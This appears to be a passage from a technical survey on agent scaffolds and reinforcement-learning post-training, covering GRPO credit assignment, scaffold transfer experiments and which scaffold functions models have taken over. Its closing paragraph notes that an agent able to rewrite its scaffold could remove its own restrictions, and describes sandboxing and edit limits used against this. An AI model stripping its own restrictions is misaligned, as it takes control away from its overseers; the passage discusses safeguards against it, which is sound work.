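Here τ is a trajectory and R(τ) is its reward. For a reasoning model, the trajectory can be a single chain of thought, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

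A widely used method called GRPO samples several attempts at the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average:

**Aᵢ = (rᵢ - mean) / standard deviation**

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success scores +1.73 and each failure -0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts and lowers it for those in the failed attempts. Nobody has to specify what good reasoning looks like. Habits such as checking a calculation become more common if they lead to right answers more often.

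For an agent, each sample is a complete run with real tool calls, and the reward often comes only at the end, for example from a test suite. The run also contains text the model didn't write, such as file contents and error messages. The trainer leaves those tokens out of the update, so the model learns to respond to this text rather than to produce it.

Working out which steps of a run deserve credit is hard. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, point out that GRPO gives every step of a run the same score. If an agent fixes the leap-year bug and then accidentally deletes the file, the run fails, and training makes all of its steps less likely, including the correct fix. In a successful run, useless steps become more likely too. Good steps appear more often in successes than in failures, so these errors partly cancel out over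 many runs, but collecting many runs is slow when a single run of a long task can take hours.

On hard tasks there may be no success to learn from. If an agent succeeds 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight contain only failures, and every attempt in those groups scores zero. A variant called GiGPO also scores each step separately by comparing actions taken from the same state in different runs.

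Compaction and sub-agents add another complication because they split a run into separate contexts. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) joins successive model calls into one training sample if each prompt begins with the previous prompt, and starts a new sample after a compaction or for a sub-agent. If every sample receives the run's final reward, a sub-agent that did its part well still gets a low reward when the main agent fails.

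### Moving a trained model to another scaffold

Polar can train a model inside an existing scaffold without changing the scaffold's code. A program placed between the model and the scaffold records every prompt and every token the model produces. Xu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, this way. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 22.6 points in Codex, 6.2 in Pi, 4.8 in Claude Code and 0.6 in Qwen Code. These figures don't show whether training in one scaffold helps in another.

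Kim and colleagues tested what happens when an agent's tools change after training. They turned the household tasks of ALFWorld into tool calls and trained agents in scaffolds that offered different amounts of help. The minimal one described each tool in a line. The richest explained the tools fully, listed those that were valid at each step and reported what the agent was carrying. The researchers then changed the format of the calls:

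| Version | Call to move to a drawer |
|---|---|
| Original | `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` |
| Renamed | `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")` |
| Renamed and merged | `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` |

Agents trained in the minimal scaffold did about as well as the others with the original tools, but their success rate fell sharply with the merged tools, even though the tasks were the same. Adding the extra help only after training worked less well than providing it throughout. However, the richer scaffolds had an unrealistic advantage because the simulator supplied the list of valid tools, which most real software doesn't have.

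Training in varied scaffolds may be a more practical remedy. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained across systematically varied scaffolds did better in unfamiliar ones than models trained in a single complex scaffold. Training can also include scaffold design. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trained an 8B model both to solve tasks and to edit its scaffold. The model performed comparably to Meta-Harness on the latter's text classification task, without needing a larger model to propose scaffold changes.

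### Will better models make scaffolds unnecessary?

Several scaffold features, such as SWE-agent's special commands and Anthropic's context resets, have already become unnecessary. Hu and colleagues saw an early sign of this in 2024, when GPT-3.5 did best with an elaborate feedback arrangement while stronger models did better with a simpler one.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the harness card, reject the idea that scaffolds will disappear. They note that as models improved, Claude Code's developers redesigned parts of its scaffold instead of removing them. The failures that Li and colleagues examined suggest that the model now starts the response to most errors but depends on the scaffold to report them. In ten pairs of runs, the agents received 192 signals that something had gone wrong, and the model began the response itself in 180 cases. It could not respond when the scaffold returned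 no usable signal, as sometimes happened with a shell that had no time limit.

| Function | How far models have taken it over |
|---|---|
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Almost entirely, in reasoning models |
| Worked examples of the action format | Almost entirely, because models train on tool calls |
| Planning templates | Mostly, though a separate planner can still help with large projects |
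| Responding to errors | Mostly, if the error reaches the model |
| Managing context | Partly: models write notes and summaries, but the scaffold builds each prompt |
| Checking finished work | Partly: models still miss their own mistakes |
| Running tools and stopping hung commands | Not at all: a model only outputs text, and isn't running while it waits |
| Storing files and records | Not at all: a model keeps nothing between calls |
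| Permissions and sandboxes | Not at all: these limits must hold when the model is wrong |

Small models have taken over much less of the scaffold's work. Wang and Huang switched off five of the six checks their scaffold makes before accepting a task as finished. The average score fell by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instructions in the prompt did not close the gap.

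As models improve, scaffolds will probably continue to need fewer instructions and special-purpose tools. Models may also write more of the remaining scaffold code. But that code will still run outside the model, and an agent that can rewrite all of it could remove its own restrictions. Zhang and colleagues ran every version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent in a sandbox with a strict time limit. They also kept the agent from changing the code that chose which versions to build on.
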